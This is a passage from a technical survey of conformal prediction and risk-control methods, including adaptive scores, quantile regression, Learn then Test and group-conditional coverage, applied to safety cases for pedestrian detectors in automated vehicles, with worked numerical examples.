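Every miss lowers coverage by the same amount, whatever its consequences. Two of the nine tissue types in the colon images are associated with cancer. If all nine were equally common, a predictor with 90% coverage could leave out the true label for 45% of the cancer-related images and for none of the others. A pathologist would judge it very differently from a predictor with the same coverage that missed only among the other seven types.

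On the road, whether a miss matters also depends on what the vehicle is about to do. If a pedestrian on the far pavement stands outside the predicted disc, the car drives past as it would have done anyway. The same error can be fatal if the pedestrian is stepping off the kerb. Suppose that such critical moments make up 2% of all pedestrian detections and that coverage is 99%. The misses could all fall outside the critical moments, or they could all fall within them, in which case half of the critical moments would be misses. Coverage alone can't rule out the second case, and there is reason to worry about it because people who step out from behind parked cars are both harder to detect and in more danger.

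Harm can also occur without a miss. If the planner brakes hard because a disc is too large, the car behind may hit the vehicle. To get from the miss rate to the accident rate, a safety case needs evidence on how often a miss leads to harm and how often harm occurs without a miss.

### A rate per prediction and a rate per hour

The error level is a fraction of predictions, but people's exposure to a vehicle is measured in hours or kilometres. Suppose a camera delivers ten images per second and one pedestrian is always in view. The detector then produces 36,000 prediction sets per hour. At an error level of 0.05, the expected number of misses is 1,800 per hour, and at 0.001 it is still 36. The error level must be below 1/36,000 to keep the expected number below one per hour. A finite threshold at that level requires about 36,000 calibration examples, and about 108,000 are needed for 95% confidence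 that the calibration set in use achieves that coverage.

The expected number of misses doesn't determine how they are spread over time. Consecutive images are nearly identical, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in one image will probably miss the same person in the next. Thirty-six misses could be separate gaps of a tenth of a second, which a planner that uses earlier images can bridge. They could also form a single gap of 3.6 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 50 metres. Blain, Thirion and Neuvial (2025), in *False Coverage Proportion Control for Conformal Prediction*, point out that the share of misses in a batch of predictions can fluctuate strongly around its average, even when that average is under control. An assessor who multiplies the error level by the number of images per hour therefore gets the average number of missed images, but can't derive the number of dangerous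 episodes from it.

One solution is to treat each complete run as one sample, as Vincent and colleagues do. Lin and Bansal also do this, scoring each simulated run by its worst moment, when the vehicles were closest together. The runs can be independent even if the images within each run depend strongly on each other, and the zero-failure bound then applies to the runs. This bounds the failure rate per run, which the assessor can convert to a rate per hour if the length of the runs is known. With six-minute runs, a bound of 1% per run allows one unsafe run per ten hours of driving. To show with 95% confidence that unsafe runs occur at most once in 10,000 hours, the developer needs about 300,000 such runs, or 30,000 hours, without a failure.

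### The question that conformal prediction answers

A Clopper–Pearson bound is a single number for the whole system, so a planner cannot use it to respond when a particular pedestrian appears. Conformal prediction gives the planner a set of possibilities to allow for in that situation, constructed to include the true one at a chosen rate. For the pedestrian detector, this set translates into a distance to keep from the reported position.

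The answer can become part of a bound on failure. If all three probabilities refer to a complete run, and a miss means that at least one prediction set in the run failed to contain the truth, then

P(unsafe) ≤ P(miss) + P(unsafe and no miss).

Conformal prediction can limit the first term on the right, provided that the developer calibrates on complete runs. The second term depends on how the planner uses correct sets. If the developer can prove that the planner never causes a collision while its sets are correct, that term is zero and the error level bounds the probability of an unsafe run. Without such a proof, someone has to count unsafe runs to estimate that probability.

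## Proofs for sets that adapt to the input and for other kinds of error

In the example with nine calibration pedestrians, every disc has a radius of 62 cm. A planner that keeps the car out of these discs leaves as much room around a person ten metres ahead in daylight as around a distant person in the rain, although the camera locates nearby people far more precisely. The coverage theorem also holds for scores that give small sets for easy inputs and large sets for hard ones.

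Researchers use the word "adaptive" for two things. An adaptive score makes the size of the set depend on the input, while the threshold stays the same after calibration. Adaptive conformal inference changes the error level during operation in response to observed misses, and it needs different proofs.

### The fixed margin of the residual score

Suppose a model f predicts the distance to a pedestrian in metres. With the residual score, s(x, y) = |y − f(x)|, and a threshold of q, the prediction set is the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q. Its centre depends on the input, but its width is always 2q.

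Suppose also that half of all pedestrians are near the car, with errors spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 m, and half are far away, with errors spread evenly between 0 and 2 m. For α = 0.1 and a large calibration set, q is 1.6 m. The intervals then contain the true distance for all near pedestrians but only 80% of far ones, which averages to 90%. The 1.6 m margin is more than three times the largest error for near pedestrians.

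### Scaled residuals

The simplest remedy is to divide the error by σ(x), an estimate of the typical error for that input:

s(x, y) = |y − f(x)| / σ(x).

The prediction set becomes f(x) ± q·σ(x). In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues trace this score to the 2002 paper that introduced split conformal prediction.

If σ(x) equals the true average error, it is 0.25 m for near pedestrians and 1 m for far ones. The scaled scores are then spread evenly from 0 to 2 in both groups, and q is 1.8. Near pedestrians get a margin of 0.45 m and far ones 1.8 m. Coverage is 90% in each group, and the average margin falls from 1.6 m to about 1.1 m.

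A bad estimate σ(x) leaves the overall coverage unchanged. If the values are reversed, with 1 m for near pedestrians and 0.25 m for far ones, q rises to 6.4. The margins are then 6.4 m for near pedestrians and 1.6 m for far ones, and overall coverage is still 90%.

Good estimates of σ are hard to get from a modern network. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) explain in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* that the developer has to learn σ from errors on the training data, which the network was trained to minimize. If the network fits its training data almost perfectly, the developer can learn little from these errors about which new inputs are hard. Practitioners often add a constant to σ(x) to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero, but this also makes the margins more alike. Where the true error is the same for all inputs, estimating σ only adds noise and lengthens the intervals.

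### Conformalized quantile regression

Romano, Patterson and Candès avoid σ by training the model to predict the two ends of the interval directly. For a target of 90%, one output estimates the 5% quantile of the distance given the image, and another estimates the 95% quantile. Training penalises underestimates and overestimates differently. For the 95% quantile, the penalty is 0.95 per metre of underestimation and 0.05 per metre of overestimation. Raising the estimate slightly therefore reduces the average penalty as long as more than 5% of true values lie above it, and the average penalty is smallest when exactly 5% do.

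These estimated quantiles, l(x) and h(x), have no guarantee of their own. Calibration corrects them with the score

s(x, y) = max{ l(x) − y, y − h(x) }.

The score is positive if y lies outside the estimated interval and negative if it lies inside. If the network estimates an interval from 19 m to 21.5 m, a true distance of 22 m scores 0.5, and a true distance of 20 m scores −1. The prediction set runs from l(x) − q to h(x) + q and contains y exactly when the score is at most q, so the rank proof applies without change. If the estimated intervals were too wide, q is negative and calibration shortens them.

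Romano and colleagues compared the three scores using neural networks on eleven public datasets with α = 0.1. The average interval length, in units of the average size of the predicted quantity, was 2.16 with plain residuals, 1.81 with scaled residuals and 1.40 with conformalized quantile regression. Average coverage was between 89.9% and 90.1% for all three. Quantile networks without calibration reached only 88.5%.

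A pedestrian who is closer to a vehicle than the lower end of the interval is in danger, whereas one beyond the upper end usually is not. With the score above, all misses could fall on the dangerous side. Romano and colleagues also prove a version that calibrates each end separately, so the developer can allow a miss rate of, say, 1% below the interval and 9% above it. In their experiments, with 5% at each end, separate calibration lengthened the average interval from 1.40 to 1.58.

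### Adaptive sets of labels

The score used for labels in the earlier examples, one minus the softmax output, applies the same cut-off to every input. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, start from an imaginary "oracle" that knows the true probability of each label for each input. The oracle sorts the labels from most to least likely and adds them to the set in that order until their probabilities total at least 1 − α. Without randomization, this is the smallest set with the target coverage for that input.

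Their method, adaptive prediction sets, uses softmax outputs in place of the true probabilities. The score of a label is

s(x, y) = (sum of the outputs of all labels ranked above y) + u × (output of y),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn anew for each object. Since softmax outputs can be wrong, calibration determines the total at which to stop. If sets with a total output of 93% contain the true label for 90% of calibration objects, the threshold for 90% coverage is 0.93.

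Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, add a penalty for low-ranked labels:

w × max(0, rank of y − r₀).

The developer chooses the penalty weight w and the number r₀ of ranks that carry no penalty. Suppose the pedestrian detector has a fourth label, pushchair, and returns the outputs below for an unclear object. The last two columns show the range of each score as u goes from 0 to 1, with w = 0.1 and r₀ = 2.

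| Label | Softmax output | One minus output | Adaptive score | Adaptive score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 |
| Cyclist | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Signpost | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.90 to 1.05 |
| Pushchair | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 to 1.00 | 1.15 to 1.20 |

The sets also depend on the other objects that the detector meets. Suppose 40% of objects are like this one and 60% are clear, with an output of 0.97 for the top label and 0.01 for each of the others, and suppose that all these outputs are the true probabilities. A large calibration set with α = 0.1 then gives these results:

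| Score | Threshold | Clear objects: labels per set, coverage | Unclear objects: labels per set, coverage | All objects: labels per set, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus output | 0.70 | 1.00, 97% | 2.00, 80% | 1.40, 90% |
| Adaptive | 0.90 | 0.93, 90% | 2.67, 90% | 1.62, 90% |
| Adaptive with penalty | 0.94 | 0.97, 94% | 2.27, 84% | 1.49, 90% |

All three scores have the same marginal coverage, but they distribute the labels and the misses differently across objects. The adaptive score has the same coverage for clear and unclear objects, but its sets are the largest on average. Unlike marginal coverage, this equal coverage depends on correct softmax outputs, which no real network has.

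With the adaptive score, about 7% of clear objects get an empty set, because the random number u raises even the top label's score above the threshold. A planner must not take an empty set to mean that the road is empty. To avoid empty sets, the developer can always include the top label, which cannot lower coverage.

The penalty matters most when there are many labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues found that the order of the least likely labels is mostly a matter of chance. If the true label is far down among these for some calibration images, the threshold rises until many sets include long lists of implausible labels. The penalty limits the length of these lists. With w = 0.01, r₀ = 5 and a threshold of 1, no label below rank 105 can enter a set. In tests on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the penalty made the sets several times smaller at the same coverage.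 A strong penalty can leave hard images with too little coverage, as with the unclear objects in the table. The proof holds for any w and r₀ that the developer chooses without using the calibration data.

### Conformal risk control

With all these scores, each answer is still either covered or missed, and the scores apply only to objects that the detector has found. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, replace this binary outcome with a loss, a number that measures how bad an output is. The expected loss is called the risk.

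For missed pedestrians, suppose the detector produces many candidate boxes, each with a confidence between 0 and 1, and reports those with a confidence of at least 1 − λ. The loss for an image is the share of its pedestrians that no reported box covers. A larger λ means more boxes and a smaller loss. Let R̂(λ) be the average loss on n calibration images and B the largest possible loss, which is 1 here. Conformal risk control chooses the smallest λ for which

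n/(n + 1) × R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Multiplying by n + 1 shows that the total calibration loss may be at most (n + 1)α − B. With 999 images, α = 0.1 and B = 1, the limit is 99. Missing one of three pedestrians in an image adds 1/3 to the total.

The proof compares the chosen setting, λ̂, with λ′, the smallest setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 images, including the new one, is at most α. Nobody can compute λ′ in practice. It does not depend on the order of the images, and by exchangeability each image is equally likely to be the new one, so the expected loss of the new image at λ′ equals the average loss over all n + 1 images, which is at most α.

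The new image adds at most B to the total loss. Whenever a setting satisfies the rule, the average over all n + 1 images at that setting is therefore at most α, which means that λ̂ is at least as large as λ′. Since the loss never increases with λ, the new image's loss at λ̂ is no larger than at λ′. Hence

E[L(λ̂)] ≤ α,

where L(λ̂) is the loss of the new image and the average is over calibration sets and new images.

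Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 if the set misses the true answer and 0 otherwise. For nine pedestrians and α = 0.2, the total calibration loss can be at most 10 × 0.2 − 1 = 1, so one pedestrian may lie outside the disc and the threshold is again 62 cm.

The theorem also requires the loss to be at most α for every image at the largest setting. A detector may produce no candidate box for a pedestrian behind a parked van, in which case no confidence threshold can recover the pedestrian. The developer can meet the requirement by defining the largest setting as an alarm that marks the whole image as possibly occupied. If calibration leads to this setting, the guarantee holds but the detector is useless.

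Other losses suit other tasks. Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, enlarge boxes around railway signals. A box that cuts off one row of a signal's pixels counts as a complete miss under conformal prediction, but only as a small error when the loss is the share of uncovered pixels.

An assessor needs to check what the loss averages over. Suppose the detector finds the only pedestrian in each of 90 images and misses all 20 pedestrians in each of ten others. The average loss per image is 10%, but the detector has missed 200 of 290 people, or 69%. The share of missed pedestrians is also undefined for images without any. If the developer sets the loss to 0 for these images and they make up 80% of the data, an average loss of 1% over all images means an average of 5% over the images that do show pedestrians. Calibrating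 only on images with pedestrians avoids this dilution.

### Why the loss must shrink as the set grows

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that this condition lets the developer search from aggressive to conservative settings and stop at the first one that satisfies the rule. Without the condition, a larger λ may have a larger loss, so the last step of the proof fails.

An artificial example shows how far this can push the risk above the target. A detector has 1,000 settings. At each of them, every image has a loss of 1 with probability 50% and 0 otherwise, independently of all other images and settings. One further setting raises the alarm and has no loss. With nine calibration images and α = 0.1, a setting passes the rule only if its total loss on those images is 0. Each of the 1,000 settings passes with probability 1/512, so at least one of them passes with probability 86%. The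 expected loss on a new image is therefore 43%, more than four times the target. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues prove that for suitably chosen losses, the risk can come arbitrarily close to B.

Such losses occur in practice. The share of false alarms among reported boxes can rise or fall as the detector reports more boxes. Similarly, if a system hands uncertain cases to a human, the error rate among its own predictions can rise or fall as it makes more of them.

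One repair is to replace the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more conservative one. The new loss never increases as the setting becomes more conservative, so the theorem applies, but the result can be very cautious. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with applying the same operation to the average loss instead of each image's loss. Using the average gives a lower curve, but *Conformal Risk Control* then offers a guarantee only for very large calibration sets.

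Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, uses stability to prove a more general result. If leaving out one example when choosing the setting raises the average loss by at most β, the risk is at most α + β. For losses that never increase, β is zero. For arbitrary losses between 0 and 1 on a grid of settings, with a safe final setting and independent data, the extra term shrinks roughly as 1/√n. With 1,000 calibration examples and 101 settings, the formula adds 7.5 percentage points to α, which is too much for most safety claims.

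### Risk-controlling prediction sets

Conformal risk control bounds the average loss over calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on images of gut polyps, using 1,000 calibration images and a 10% target for the loss, which was the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits, the loss averaged 9.9% with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so it must have exceeded 10% in many splits. An assessor who wants a bound for the particular calibration set in use needs a different guarantee.

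*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives a guarantee in the same two-part form as Vovk's theorem: with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, the risk at the chosen setting is at most α.

For each setting λ, the developer uses the calibration losses to compute an upper confidence bound on the risk, then chooses the smallest λ for which the bound is below α at that setting and all larger ones. If the risk never increases with λ, only the bound at λ*, the setting where the true risk equals α, has to hold, even though the developer checks many settings and each could pass by luck. The developer can choose a setting with risk above α only if the bound at λ* is below α, and therefore below the true risk there. This happens with probability at most δ.

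The simplest confidence bound adds the margin from Vovk's formula, √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), to the average calibration loss. With 999 examples, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the total calibration loss can be at most about 61, compared with 99 under conformal risk control. If the loss is always 0 or 1, the exact binomial calculation raises the limit to 84, and Bates and colleagues recommend always using it in that case. For other bounded losses, they recommend a bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which accounts for how much the losses vary.

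The loss can also reflect the severity of a mistake. In an example with brain scans, Bates and colleagues assign a loss of 100 to leaving out a stroke and 0.1 to leaving out a normal finding. This partly answers the objection that coverage treats all misses alike, but larger maximum losses require more data. Conformal risk control requires at least B/α − 1 examples, where B is the maximum loss. For α = 0.1, raising B from 1 to 10 increases the minimum from 9 examples to 99.

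### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, drop the condition that the loss must shrink. They treat each setting as a hypothesis to test, in four steps:

1. List a finite number of settings before looking at the calibration data. A setting may combine several parameters, such as a confidence threshold and a box margin.
2. For each setting, state the hypothesis that its risk exceeds α.
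3. Compute a p-value, which bounds the probability of a calibration loss this low if the hypothesis were true.
4. Reject hypotheses with a procedure that keeps the probability of even one false rejection at or below δ. The rejected hypotheses correspond to the certified settings.

With probability at least 1 − δ, all certified settings have a risk of at most α. The developer may then pick any of them, even by comparing their performance on the same calibration data. The method may also certify no settings. This would be the usual result in the example with 1,000 useless settings, because even a setting with a risk of exactly 10% has a 39% chance of producing no losses on nine images.

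*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives a simple p-value for losses between 0 and 1. When the average calibration loss R̂ is below α, it is

p = exp(−2n(α − R̂)²).

For 1,000 examples, α = 0.1 and an average loss of 5%, the p-value is 0.7%. To test 100 settings with δ = 0.05, the developer can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of settings. The p-value must then be at most 0.05%, so this setting fails. To pass, it would need an average loss of 3.8% or less.

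The developer can avoid the correction by testing the settings in an order fixed in advance, for example from most to least cautious, and stopping at the first failure. Each test can then use the full δ, because a false certificate requires the first unsafe setting in the order to pass. An average loss of up to 6.1% is now low enough to pass, so the setting with 5% passes if all earlier ones do. The guarantee holds for any order fixed in advance, but a bad order may end the search before it reaches a useful setting.

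The method can also bound several risks at the same time. Angelopoulos and colleagues apply it to an object detector with separate limits on missed objects, badly drawn outlines and wrong labels. A setting is acceptable only if it meets all three limits.

| Method | What it bounds | Condition on the loss | Condition on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction, any score | Probability of a miss, averaged over calibration sets | 1 for a miss, 0 otherwise | Exchangeable |
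| Conformal risk control | Expected loss, averaged over calibration sets | Bounded; never increases as the set grows | Exchangeable |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets | Expected loss with the calibration set in use, with probability at least 1 − δ | Never increases as the set grows; bounded for the formulas above | Independent draws from one distribution |
| Learn then Test | One or more risks at every certified setting, with probability at least 1 − δ | Any loss with a valid p-value | Independent draws from one distribution |

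Andéol and colleagues point out the difference in the last column, which matters for recorded driving. Suppose a developer shuffles 1,000 images from ten drives and calibrates on most of them. The shuffled images are exchangeable, so conformal risk control keeps its average guarantee for the rest of the archive. But images from one drive share the weather, the camera and often the same pedestrians, so the formulas for independent data would overstate the evidence about future drives. The developer can instead count each drive as one example, as with complete runs, but n then falls to ten. For a loss of at most 1, conformal risk control then cannot support an α below 1/11, or about 9%. For a yes-or-no loss, ten drives without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the risk is at most 26%.

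## Theorems on coverage for particular inputs and groups

Coverage of 90% over all frames is compatible with 0% on a scene type that makes up 5% of them, provided the other frames reach 94.7%, since 0.95 × 94.7% = 90%. If the scene type is a crossing against a low sun, the detector could fail at every such crossing and still have the coverage that its safety case claims. An assessor would therefore prefer conditional coverage, which applies the target to each particular input x:

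P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every input

Vovk's 2012 paper, which contains the guarantee for most calibration sets, also proves that no useful method can have conditional coverage at every input for every data distribution. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved a similar result in 2014, and *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) restates both. A method that had conditional coverage at every input for every distribution would have to produce prediction sets of infinite average length at almost every input, except at inputs that recur with positive probability. The exception covers inputs such as weather codes but not, in practice, camera images, which almost never repeat exactly.

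The theorem holds because a finite data set can't rule out unusual behaviour at an input it doesn't contain. Suppose a developer has 999 calibration examples and wants a 90% interval for the distance to a pedestrian. Take any image x and a neighbourhood of similar images with a total probability of one in a million. In one world, distances in this neighbourhood follow the same pattern as elsewhere. In a second world, they are spread evenly between 0 and 100 m whatever the image shows, and everything else is the same. The calibration set has a 99.9% chance of containing no image from the neighbourhood. The developer then has the same data in both worlds and computes the same interval for x.

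In the second world, 90% coverage at x requires the interval to contain at least 90 of the 100 metres on average. Its average length in the first world must therefore be at least 89.9 m, although a few metres would be enough there. Because x was arbitrary, the same holds for nearly every image, and widening the 100 m range lengthens the interval without limit. Any of the detector's three labels could be the only correct one in the neighbourhood, so each must appear in the set about 90% of the time, and the average set contains about 2.7 labels.

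A developer could match these sizes without any data by ignoring the image and returning every possible answer with 90% probability and an empty set otherwise. This procedure has 90% conditional coverage for every image.

Barber and colleagues cite several methods whose coverage approaches the target at each input as the data set grows, provided that the distribution changes smoothly between neighbouring inputs. Because of that assumption, the guarantee is not distribution-free. It also doesn't establish a definite level of coverage for a calibration set of a given size.

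Coverage at a single input is an odd target for image labels. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) point out in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* that the label of a dog picture is always "dog", so nothing is random once the image is fixed. A calibrated detector either covers that image or misses it, so we need a group of inputs to talk about how often it covers the label.

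### The price of covering every group above a given size

Barber and colleagues relax the goal accordingly. The user chooses a minimum probability δ, and coverage has to reach the target in every group G of inputs that is at least that common:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) ≥ 1 − α whenever P(X ∈ G) ≥ δ.

Running split conformal prediction at error level αδ guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α in every group with probability at least δ. The misses in a group are a subset of all misses, so their total probability is at most αδ. Dividing by the group's probability, which is at least δ, gives a miss rate of at most α within the group. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the error level is 0.005, so marginal coverage of 99.5% ensures at least 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of inputs. The minimum number of calibration examples rises from 9 to 199. With 499 examples, the threshold is the second-largest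 calibration score.

The main theorem of Barber and colleagues is that no method can do essentially better. Let L(1 − α) be the shortest average length with which somebody who knew the true distribution could reach marginal coverage of 1 − α. If no single input has positive probability, every method that achieves the relaxed goal has an average length of at least

the minimum over c between 0 and 1 of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ).

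At c = 1 this is L(1 − αδ), the length of the simple solution. Smaller values of c correspond to sometimes returning an empty set and otherwise a larger one, which lowers the average length in a few cases. If the model's errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread everywhere, c = 1 gives the minimum for α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The intervals then extend 2.81 standard deviations to each side instead of 1.64, so they are 71% longer than ordinary 90% intervals. When large errors are more common than under a normal distribution, the increase can be much greater.

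The goal is this hard to meet because it allows any group. Suppose a method misses 2% of inputs overall. Those inputs, together with another 3% chosen at random, form a group containing 5% of all inputs, and the method misses 40% of that group. This assumes that the input determines whether the method misses, as it does when an image determines its label. When the answers are noisy, the data still can't rule out such a group, because each input is seen only once and a fixed answer for every input would explain the data equally well.

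Barber and colleagues also study restricted families of groups, because nobody needs a guarantee for a group assembled from a detector's own mistakes. They measure the richness of a family by its VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the family can pick out every subset. Useful intervals are possible if the VC dimension is small compared with δn. But if the family can pick out every subset of almost any 2n + 2 points, the lower bound above applies again, at least for methods that have to work with all exchangeable data.

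A natural family would be all sets of images within some pixel-by-pixel distance of a central image. For images with a million pixel values, this family has a VC dimension of 1,000,001. With fewer than 500,000 calibration images, coverage for "similar images" is therefore as demanding as coverage for every group above δ.

### Separate calibration for each group

If the groups are few and do not overlap, the developer can compute a separate threshold from each group's calibration examples and give each new input the threshold of its group. The rank proof then works within each group. Vovk and colleagues called this method Mondrian conformal prediction, after the rectangles in Mondrian's paintings.

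At an error level of 0.05, each group needs at least 19 examples for a finite threshold and 59 for 95% confidence in the threshold's coverage. If the confidence has to hold for ten groups at once, a Bonferroni correction raises the 59 to 104. If one pedestrian in 1,000 appears in rain at night, a developer who records traffic at random has to label about 59,000 pedestrians to obtain 59 in that group. Recording only on rainy nights requires less labeling, and the theorem still applies because only the examples within a group have to be exchangeable with new ones from that group. This condition would not hold if all 59 pedestrians came from a single wet street.

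The vehicle must also identify which group each input belongs to during operation. It can detect whether its headlights are on, but it may not be able to detect that a parked van hides half of a pedestrian. When the vehicle can't identify the group, the developer can apply the largest of the group thresholds to every input. This preserves coverage in all groups but makes the prediction sets larger.

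Groups can also be defined by true label. The vehicle does not need the true label to form a prediction set, because it compares each candidate label's score with the threshold for that label. This gives class-conditional coverage. For example, at least 95% of actual pedestrians have "pedestrian" in their prediction sets. This does not guarantee that 95% of the objects with the set {signpost} are signposts. If pedestrians are much more common than signposts, most of these objects could be pedestrians.

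With a single threshold, coverage can differ widely between classes. Ding and colleagues calibrated an ImageNet classifier for 90% coverage with 50,000 images and measured 89.8% overall. Coverage was 99.2% for flamingos but 50.8% for water jugs. A separate threshold for each class corrects this if each class has enough calibration examples. At α = 0.1, coverage for a class with ten examples has an 11% chance of falling below 80%, and a class with fewer than nine appears in every prediction set.

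### Clustered classes

For problems with hundreds of classes, Ding and colleagues propose an intermediate solution that uses one threshold per cluster of similar classes. They use part of the calibration data to describe each class by several quantiles of its scores, such as the median and the 90% quantile, and group classes with similar quantiles using a standard clustering algorithm. They then compute each cluster's threshold from the rest of the data. Classes too rare to cluster get the threshold computed from all classes.

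The table shows some of their results with one minus the softmax output as the score and a coverage target of 90%. The gap is the average absolute difference between a class's coverage and the target, in percentage points. iNaturalist is a collection of plant and animal photographs, divided here into 663 classes of very unequal size.

| Thresholds | ImageNet, 10 images per class: gap, labels per set | ImageNet, 75 per class: gap, labels per set | iNaturalist, 75 per class on average: gap, labels per set |
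|---|---|---|---|
| One for all classes | 5.2, 1.9 | 5.2, 1.9 | 7.0, 3.2 |
| One per class | 7.7, 354 | 2.8, 4.2 | 4.8, 55 |
| One per cluster | 4.9, 2.5 | 2.8, 2.7 | 5.3, 3.8 |

On ImageNet, with 75 images per class, clustering matches the coverage gap of separate calibration and produces smaller prediction sets. On iNaturalist, separate calibration has a slightly smaller coverage gap, but its prediction sets contain 55 labels on average because many classes are rare.

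The guarantee for clusters is weaker, however, because it holds only for each cluster as a whole. For a single class, coverage is at least 1 − α − ε, where ε is the largest difference between the score distributions of two classes in the same cluster, and nobody knows ε exactly. The rarest classes have no guarantee of their own. Ding and colleagues recommend a separate threshold for each class once the rarest class has about 100 examples. A pedestrian detector with three or four labels can easily meet that condition, so there is little reason to rely on clusters in its safety case. For a system that recognizes several hundred kinds of traffic sign, clustering may be the only practical option.

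### Overlapping groups

Most hazards overlap, so separate calibration would need a threshold for every combination, such as a child pedestrian who is far away in the rain. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) avoids this by replacing the fixed threshold with a sum of adjustments, one for each group that contains the input. If the adjustments are 40 cm for all pedestrians, 20 cm for night and 25 cm for rain, a pedestrian on a rainy night gets a disc with a radius of 85 cm.

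The method finds the adjustments by minimising the same lopsided penalty that trains a network to predict quantiles. At the minimum, no small change to the night adjustment can lower the penalty. This forces the share of night-time scores above the threshold to equal α, apart from scores that lie exactly on it. As in full conformal prediction, the fit includes the new example with each possible answer in turn, so the same share applies to it. For independent data and every group G on the list, it follows that

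1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) ≤ 1 − α + m/((n + 1) P(X ∈ G)),

where m is the number of groups and the upper bound requires continuous scores. With 999 calibration examples and three groups, coverage in a group that makes up 10% of inputs exceeds the target by at most 3 percentage points. With 20 groups, the upper bound for a group of 1% is above 100%, so the sets for that group may include every answer.

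Fitting the adjustments without the new example is simpler, but the coverage guarantee no longer holds. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, coverage fell noticeably below the target when the number of adjustments was 5% to 10% of the number of calibration examples.

The guarantee covers the listed groups but not their intersections. Suppose 20% of pedestrians appear at night, 10% in rain and 2% in both, with 90% coverage for night and for rain. Misses in the rain then make up 1% of all pedestrians. If they all occur at night, coverage on rainy nights is only 50%. An assessor who cares about rainy nights has to insist on listing them as a group.

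Gibbs and colleagues also allow smooth weightings of the inputs instead of groups, including families of weightings so rich that exact coverage is impossible. For these families, the method uses a penalty to limit how freely the threshold can vary, and it estimates the coverage reached under each weighting. This does not guarantee the target coverage, but users can see from the estimates where coverage is likely to fall short.

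### How fast the error can shrink

These group guarantees are averages over calibration sets. In *Two fundamental limits for uncertainty quantification in predictive inference*, Areces, Cheng and colleagues (2024) study how accurate the coverage can be with the one calibration set in use. They chose this measure because a procedure that returns every possible output nine times out of ten satisfies all the averaged definitions.

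For a family of groups with VC dimension d, they prove that no way of setting thresholds can guarantee an average error in coverage smaller than a constant times

√(dα(1 − α)/n),

provided n is large enough compared with d. The proof considers d separate inputs, each of which needs its own threshold. On average, each has only n/d examples, and a threshold estimated from so few has an error of about this size. For α = 0.1 and 100 examples per input, the square root is 3 percentage points, the same as the standard deviation of coverage for a single group with 99 examples.

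In the worst case, therefore, sharing data between groups does not reduce the amount of data needed. Achieving the same accuracy for ten times as many unrelated groups takes about ten times as many examples, and halving the error takes four times as many examples. Areces and colleagues show that the error of the estimator underlying Gibbs and colleagues' method already shrinks at the fastest possible rate in d and n. A better algorithm could only improve the constant or exploit similarities between groups in a particular application.

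### Measuring conditional coverage

An assessor who doubts the choice of groups can check whether coverage varies across the test data. In *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) sorted ImageNet pictures into bins by the classifier's confidence and the rank it gave the true label. Overall coverage was 90%, but the average gap across the bins was 33 percentage points. Coverage was worst where the classifier was confident and wrong.

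Part of this result is unavoidable, since a set of likely labels will usually miss a true label that the classifier ranks low. The dependence on confidence is more worrying for a planner, because a confident detector produces small sets and the planner gets no warning. Kaur and colleagues compute the ratio between an image's distance to training images of the predicted class and its distance to those of other classes. They then use the method of Gibbs and colleagues to let the threshold depend on this ratio and on the confidence. This reduced the gap to 24 points but increased the average set size from 4.3 labels to 22.4.

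They also tested the methods on photographs of skin conditions across six skin types. The lowest coverage for any type was 86% with a single threshold, 86% with separate calibration for each type, and 87% with the new method. The theorem for separate calibration guarantees 90% only on average over calibration sets, and the lowest of six measured values will tend to fall below that average.

Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, treat finding inputs with poor coverage as a prediction problem. They record whether each test example's prediction set contained the true answer, and train a second model to predict this from the input. If coverage is 90% for every input, no model can do better than always predicting 90%. A model that does better on examples it was not trained on has identified inputs with higher or lower coverage.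 With a suitable scoring rule, its advantage over the constant prediction estimates the average absolute difference between conditional coverage and the target.

To compare this with older diagnostics, they simulated data with eight input features, only one of which affected the size of the errors. One group of prediction sets came from standard conformal prediction with a fixed width. The other used the true quantiles, so its conditional coverage was perfect. With 1,500 test examples, the results were:

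| Diagnostic | Fixed-width sets | Perfect sets |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference from the target, estimated with a second model | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |
| Average gap across automatically formed clusters | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Lowest coverage in any slice of the input space | 74% | 79% |

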